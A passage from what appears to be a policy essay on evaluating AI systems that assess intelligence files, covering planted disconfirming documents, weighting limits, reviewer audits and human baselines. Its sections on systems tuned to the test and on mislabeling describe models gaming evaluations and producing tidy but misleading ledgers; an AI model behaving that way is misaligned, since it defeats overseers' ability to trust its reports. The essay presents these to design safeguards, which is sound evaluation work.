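Classification rules may make this more common. If an AI system could reveal classified material it has been exposed to, ODNI's default is to classify its output at the highest level found in that material. So an agency that wants to circulate a model's assessments widely has a reason to keep the most sensitive reports from the model. Directive 505 also ties AI systems' access to the agencies' general duty to share information, but it allows exemptions.

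The record should therefore name the access level, as in "1,960 of the 2,000 documents available at this level". It can't always state how many documents are above that level, since the number may be secret. A person with wider access could search the closed compartments for evidence against the judgment and report only whether the judgment should stand. If an agency has nobody to spare for this, the judgment isn't checked against those documents, as happens with human analysts who lack the clearance.

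### False balance

A rule about contradictory documents could lead a model to give rumors the same weight as good intercepts. To try to avoid this, the draft requires only a reason for setting a report aside, such as "The source has never been near the port." An assessment doesn't have to include a paragraph on the contrary case if the evidence is too weak to deserve one.

The minimum use rate is more of a problem, because a system could pass by giving every contrary document too much weight. In the earlier example, full use of a planted document lowers the probability from 75 to 50 percent. A model that gave the document double weight would lower it to 25 percent and still pass a test that set only a minimum effect.

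The agency can fix this with an upper limit. If it accepts effects from 0.5 to 1.5 times the correct size, the model's answer must fall between 37 and 63 percent. The agency should also plant documents that deserve no weight, such as a report from a known fabricator, and check that the model disregards them.

### Systems tuned to the test

A vendor that knows how an agency tests models may train its model to do well on planted documents without improving how it handles real ones. The agency should write the planted documents itself, keep them from vendors, and replace some each time it repeats the test. Replacing a quarter of the 60 pairs would take about ten hours of writing. If the model does much better on the old documents than on the new ones, someone has probably tuned it to the old ones.

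Planted documents will be harder to keep secret as agencies buy from more companies, because the same documents may pass through several companies' models. Ellis wants the CIA to use several vendors, and Trump's memo tells agencies to do the same, according to Insurance Journal. But the agency could also compare the models on the same file. Directive 505 provides for a central registry of AI models, which could hold the results.

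Mislabeling can also make the counts misleading. A system has to give fewer reasons when it labels fewer documents contradictory, so an unreliable or badly tuned model could produce a short, clean record by marking most of the file irrelevant. The best safeguard is to check a random sample of the documents marked irrelevant, though a small sample will reveal only widespread mislabeling.

### Reviewers who trust a tidy ledger

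A reviewer may approve a ledger without opening a document because all 2,000 rows are complete and the totals match. Directive 505 requires that people be able to review, challenge and reject what an AI system finds, but someone who approves 2,000 rows in ten minutes hasn't used that ability.

The agency can measure how carefully reviewers read by putting false rows into a copy of the ledger, such as a contrary report marked irrelevant or a reason that the document doesn't support. Suppose a reviewer catches four of ten false rows and finds six genuine errors. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, she has caught about 40 percent of the genuine errors, so there were probably about 15, of which about nine remain. Reviewers should know that the agency does this, because telling them is fairer and may lead them to read more carefully.

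### Whether human analysts would pass

Human analysts would probably fail some of these tests too. Before the Iraq war, the Army's rocket experts never received the Energy Department's reports on the tubes, and CIA analysts counted contrary evidence as support. If the people in the University of Michigan experiments started from even odds, they typically moved only about a quarter as far on the logarithmic scale as their own readings of the evidence implied. They would then have failed even a lenient test that required half the correct effect.

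The most relevant comparisons between people and models come from fields other than intelligence analysis. In the studies described earlier, human summaries were more informative than those of recent models. Physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, while AI judges were much worse at catching omissions. Neither result shows how well a trained analyst would use a file of conflicting reports. The mission-analysis benchmark, which most resembles intelligence work, had no human-written briefs for comparison.

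An agency could run the comparison itself, but only on small files. A person needs about 30 hours to read 600 reports of 750 words, and would still remember them when rereading them in a different order. A 30-report file takes an hour and a half. Sixty analysts could each read one copy, half with a planted disconfirming document and half with its confirming twin, for 90 hours in total. That could detect a gap in use rates as large as 90 versus 60 percent. Detecting a smaller gap would take more analysts, as would testing a group whose estimates varied a lot to begin with.

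Measuring a human baseline would be worth the effort, because a pass mark set without one could lead to worse assessments. If a model uses 75 percent of disconfirming documents and the analysts it would replace use 60 percent, rejecting the model for missing the 80 percent mark leaves the official worse off. Use rates are only part of the comparison, though. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) also treats judging between competing interpretations, bringing out dissent and building consensus as central to analysts' work, and these tests barely measure those skills.

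People may also have an advantage as a group. If three analysts each have a 30 percent chance of missing a report, and they miss things for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. Three runs of one model may all miss it because of the same search setting. Analysts who share training and have read the same earlier assessments aren't fully independent either, but the 2002 estimate on Iraq still included dissents from two agencies. Such dissents might become rarer if every agency used the same model.

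The same arithmetic is also a reason to use people and models together. If an analyst misses 30 percent of contrary reports and a model misses 20 percent, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss only 6 percent. To get that benefit, the analyst has to search part of the file herself before she sees the model's draft.
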